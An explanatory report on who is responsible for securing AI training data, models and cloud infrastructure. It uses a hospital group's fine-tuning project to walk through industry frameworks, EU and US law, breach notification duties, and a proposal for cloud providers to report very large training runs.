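The same division applies after a break-in. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS responds to incidents in the service, and customers respond to those on their own side. If an intruder logs in with a valid key, as at Uber, the cloud service may be working as designed, and the customer has to investigate.

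The party responsible for a task also may not bear the full cost when it goes wrong. Standard cloud contracts often cap the provider's liability at what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the hospital group paid $5,000 that year, and a breach at the provider forced the group to send letters to 50,000 patients at $1 each. Under such a cap, the group could recover at most $5,000 of the $50,000 it spent on letters, even if the provider admitted fault.

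The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, tried to clarify the division for AI in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026). The main principle is that every component should have exactly one accountable party, who answers for the result even if others do the work. CoSAI notes that AWS had not published an AI version of its shared responsibility model at the time.

CoSAI doesn't follow this principle in its own tables. For rented machines, it marks every layer as both "customer-owned", which it defines as the customer being fully accountable, and "provider-managed", which means the provider owns and operates it. CoSAI may mean that each side runs its own part of a layer, but the two sides could not use the table to settle a dispute.

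Its treatment of fine-tuning is also confusing. One table makes the model provider accountable and the application developer responsible, with the cloud provider in a supporting role. This suits a model provider that helps customers tune its closed model, but makes little sense for an open-weight model, whose publisher may not know that the hospital group exists. A separate table for managed platforms assigns fine-tuning decisions and training data to the customer, which is closer to how these services work.

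### What falls between the parties

A key that the hospital group lends to its labelling vendor can easily become nobody's responsibility. The cloud provider treats anyone with a valid key as an authorised user, while the vendor may assume the group monitors its own storage. Cursor's training traces were exposed through a key it had given to Fireworks. The group should give each vendor a separate key that opens one folder and expires when the job ends, and assign someone on its staff to check that it has expired.

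A contract may also leave out intermediate checkpoints if it mentions only datasets and final models. If a managed service keeps checkpoints, the hospital group may not see them. The group should ask how long the service keeps them and get a written promise to delete them.

The vendor may also pass some of the labelling to another firm. The group might have checked the vendor's staff and computers without knowing that half the reports went elsewhere. A cloud provider can also rent its machines from another company, which is how the second break-in at Fireworks began. A list of suppliers helps only if it includes the suppliers' suppliers and shows what data each one receives.

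A single setting can change who holds the data. Securosis, a security research firm, criticised AWS for introducing a setting that let Anthropic hold customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anyone with a suitable key could switch it on for a whole account with one command. According to AWS's abuse-detection page, AWS keeps the traffic and doesn't share it with model providers, so the setting may have changed or the page may cover a different option. Securosis accepted that customers are responsible for their settings, but objected that AWS had given them no warning.

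### Newer schemes for dividing the work

Governments and standards bodies have started to define roles beyond those of the cloud provider and its customer. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) became the basis for a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which national standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt.

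Both define a "developer" as anyone who creates or adapts a model, and a "system operator" as anyone who puts it to use. They also introduce the "data custodian", who controls the data's permissions and integrity, or sets the policies for its use. The hospital group has all three roles. As custodian, it must make sure the model's intended use suits the sensitivity of the reports.

The labelling vendor is less clearly a custodian, because it influences the integrity of the labels but doesn't decide who may use the reports. ETSI lists custodians among those mainly responsible for securing the supply chain, yet every specific requirement under that heading is for developers or system operators. ETSI gives the cloud provider no role of its own and only recommends that developers and operators make sure their cloud contracts support the requirements. The UK government says that companies which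 offer models without developing or deploying them are probably outside its code, which could exclude some model hosts.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) has the opposite gap, with a role for cloud providers but no separate one for data providers. Its other four roles are model providers, application providers, AI customers and companies that run AI platforms. The matrix contains 243 control objectives in 18 areas. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the June 2026 version added an area for model security, with 13 controls on subjects such as protecting weights. The hospital group could send its cloud provider the questionnaire that comes with the matrix. The provider fills it in itself, so the answers are a starting point for further questions.

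The joint guidance from the FBI and its partners, the most useful source on data suppliers, recommends that the supplier sign the original dataset and that anyone who later changes it sign the new version. It also recommends that the buyer check the data before accepting it, sign it on arrival and consider requiring a formal certificate that it contains no known compromised data. Neither a signature nor a certificate can cover tampering that the supplier hasn't noticed.

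The table combines the duties in these schemes with the gaps between them.

| Party | Main security duties | What often remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Classify the data, control access, check that the use suits its sensitivity | Who watches keys lent to suppliers |
| Data provider, including a labelling vendor | Check quality, record origins, protect privacy, sign data and changes | Who checks its subcontractors |
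| Model developer | Separate training from other work, protect data and weights, test the model, plan for recovery | Who deletes intermediate checkpoints |
| Model provider | Test the model, document its data and weaknesses, publish file hashes | Who answers for the model after others fine-tune it |
| Cloud provider | Secure the infrastructure, offer encryption and access controls, report platform incidents | Who checks its own suppliers |

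The hospital group could turn this into a one-page list naming the person responsible for each key, dataset, checkpoint and model in its project. That would be more useful than adopting any one scheme in full, because each scheme leaves out a party the group depends on.

### Personal data in the EU

All these schemes are voluntary, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is binding. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. There is no category called "data owner". A company can buy a dataset and still have no right to train on it. It can also be a controller without seeing the data, as the EU's highest court confirmed in 2018.

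The hospital group is the controller of the reports. The labelling vendor and the cloud provider are normally processors, so each needs a contract that limits it to the group's instructions. If the vendor used the reports to train its own model, it would be deciding on a new purpose and so become a controller for that use, with all a controller's duties. The company that published the starting model is neither a controller nor a processor of the reports, as long as it never receives any.

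Both controllers and processors must provide security that matches the risk. A processor also needs the controller's permission before it passes data to a subcontractor (a sub-processor), and must impose the same data protection duties on it. If the subcontractor fails to meet them, the processor remains fully liable to the controller. These rules partly settle who is responsible for subcontracted labelling and for a provider's own cloud supplier, but only for personal data. They cover a stolen adapter only if it contains personal data, which is hard to determine because a model can memorise reports.

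EU governments want to simplify these rules and announced their negotiating position on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the position includes one place in each country for reporting incidents and an exemption, with safeguards, for using sensitive data to develop AI. Talks with the European Parliament can start only after Parliament agrees its own position. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), governments also propose longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations have to report. Until a final law takes effect, the hospital group has to follow the existing rules.

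### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider" of an AI system, a term that includes an organisation that develops a system for its own use. The hospital group would therefore be the provider of its own model. If the model counts as high-risk, Article 15 requires cybersecurity appropriate to its purpose. The article mentions poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and attacks on confidentiality.

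Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The hospital group could use this to ask its cloud provider and labelling vendor for security records. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The group might therefore need an agreement with the publisher of a language model it downloaded, and it is hard to see how a small customer would get one.

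These rules were due to start in August 2026 but do not apply yet, because an amending law, published on July 24, 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, delayed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for AI that is a regulated product or part of one. A model that sorts radiology reports may well count as a medical device, which would give it the later date, but the earlier date could apply if the hospitals used it to triage emergency patients.

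The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A company that runs such a model on rented machines therefore has a legal duty to secure the cloud provider's buildings, and can meet that duty only through its contract with the cloud provider.

### Leaving a cloud, and supervising it

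The EU's Data Act has given customers a right to switch cloud providers since September 2025. A provider can require at most two months' notice and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. From January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching, including for moving data out of their network. The hospital group, which might have paid $9,000 to move 100 terabytes of scans, would then pay nothing. If it only copies data to a second cloud while staying with the first, the first provider can still charge what the transfer costs.

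The Data Act lets customers take their data and digital assets, but not the provider's trade secrets. It doesn't mention adapters. The hospital group has a good argument that an adapter trained on its reports belongs with its other data, but a tuning service could reply that the adapter reveals how its system works. Settling this in the contract would be safer.

Banks have stronger regulatory support in the EU. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how to leave those that support important functions. The firms remain responsible for meeting the rules when they outsource, but EU supervisors can inspect suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. In November 2025, the supervisors designated the first 19, including AWS, Google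 Cloud and Microsoft.

DORA doesn't cover hospitals, but many fall under NIS2, a broader EU cybersecurity law that also covers cloud providers. NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to manage the risks from their direct suppliers, so the hospital group would have to include the labelling vendor in its security planning.

### US state law

Ownership of data does matter in US breach laws, which every state has. In California, a business that owns or licenses personal data must tell the people affected by a breach, and since January 2026 it has had to do so within 30 days, with some exceptions. A business that only holds the data must tell the owner or licensee immediately. A hospital must also follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which gives a vendor up to 60 days to tell the hospital about a breach. The hospital can ask for a much shorter deadline in the contract.

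California also has two newer laws on AI developers. One requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets and whether any were bought or licensed. The other applies mainly to large developers of frontier models, which must publish how they protect unreleased weights. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury.

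### If the labelling vendor is breached

Suppose the hospital group is in the EU, and a firm that labels reports for its vendor discovers that an intruder has copied 10,000 of them. The notices should go as follows:

1. The subcontractor tells the vendor, and the vendor tells the hospital group, each without undue delay.
2. The group reports the breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
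3. If the risk to patients is high, the group also tells them without undue delay. This is likely with readable health records, but usually unnecessary if the intruder got only encrypted files and no key.
4. If NIS2 covers the group and the incident seriously disrupts its services, it sends the national cybersecurity authority an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72.
5. If the files include reports from partner hospitals, the group tells those hospitals too, so they can meet their own duties.

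The 72 hours normally start when the vendor informs the group, so delays earlier in the chain don't put the group in breach of its deadline, but they do leave patients unprotected. Notion waited weeks to hear from Fireworks. If the contracts allowed 24 hours at each of the first two steps, the longest delay before the authority heard would be

24 + 24 + 72 = 120 hours, or five days

Removing patients' names makes the first step less certain. The EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that data with the names removed may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. The vendor might then argue that the GDPR does not require it to report the breach. The reports remain personal data for the hospital group, which can match them to patients. The contract should therefore require the vendor to report any breach involving the group's files, whether or not the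 vendor considers them personal data.

An intruder who changes labels without copying anything can also cause a reportable breach, because the GDPR's definition includes unlawful alteration. The group would have to find out whether the wrong labels had reached patients' records or only the training set. Either way, it should stop using models trained on the batch until it has checked them.

If the vendor held a key to the group's cloud storage, the group should first revoke that key. The vendor is the controller of its own employees' data, so it has to notify the authority itself if the intruder also took that data.

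Patients can claim compensation from the hospital group even if the vendor caused the breach, unless the group proves that it was in no way responsible. If the vendor was also at fault, the group can recover the vendor's share. Choosing a vendor that can pay that share is therefore part of the security decision.

### Should cloud providers check on their customers?

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud providers should have duties to the government in addition to their existing duties to customers. Besides securing their infrastructure, providers would verify who their customers are, keep records of very large computing jobs, check what kind of work those jobs involve, and refuse service to customers who break the rules. Banks already do something similar to prevent money laundering.

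The proposal relies on the fact that large training runs are hard to hide from whoever owns the machines. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 GPUs, each of which does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in AI rules, would take

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12,500,000 seconds, or about 145 days

The cloud provider already knows how many GPUs the customer is paying for and for how long. Heim and colleagues argue that the provider can usually tell from this information, along with technical measurements that don't reveal the customer's data, how much computing a job used and whether it was training or everyday use of a model. The provider wouldn't have to read the customer's code, data or weights.

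Small jobs would be unaffected. If the hospital group trains its 8-billion-parameter model on 15 million tokens, at roughly six operations per parameter per token, it needs

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 15,000,000 = 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is about 140 million times below the threshold. A rule requiring identity checks for every customer would still affect the group, though it already has to give its name and pay the bill.

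Privacy is harder to protect for large developers. A record of how many GPUs a company uses, and when, can reveal its plans even if nobody sees its data. Governments might ask for more over time, such as whether the training data includes dangerous biology. The provider couldn't answer that from billing records, and sealed hardware would prevent it from inspecting the data. Attestation could prove a few agreed facts without exposing everything, but only if the customer runs software designed for it.

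The largest cloud providers also have a conflict of interest, because they compete with their own customers in AI. A duty to inspect suspicious jobs would give them a reason to look closely at rivals' work, and they could use a duty to refuse service as an excuse to cut a rival off. An independent body could review refusals, and providers could keep compliance staff apart from their AI teams. Small cloud providers would have far fewer customers than large ones over which to spread the cost of the checks.

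Evasion may be the most difficult problem. A developer can train for a while at one provider, save a checkpoint and continue at another. If it divides a run of 10²⁶ operations equally among four providers, each sees only 2.5 × 10²⁵. To detect this, the providers or a government would have to combine their records, which would make the privacy problem worse. The developer could also use front companies, buy its own machines or rent them in a country without such rules, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international cooperation essential. A criminal who wants to misuse an existing open-weight model needs so much less computing that they would never reach the threshold.

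The proposal is therefore best suited to informing governments about very large training runs by companies that mostly obey the law. Heim and colleagues used the example of a 2023 US executive order that directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
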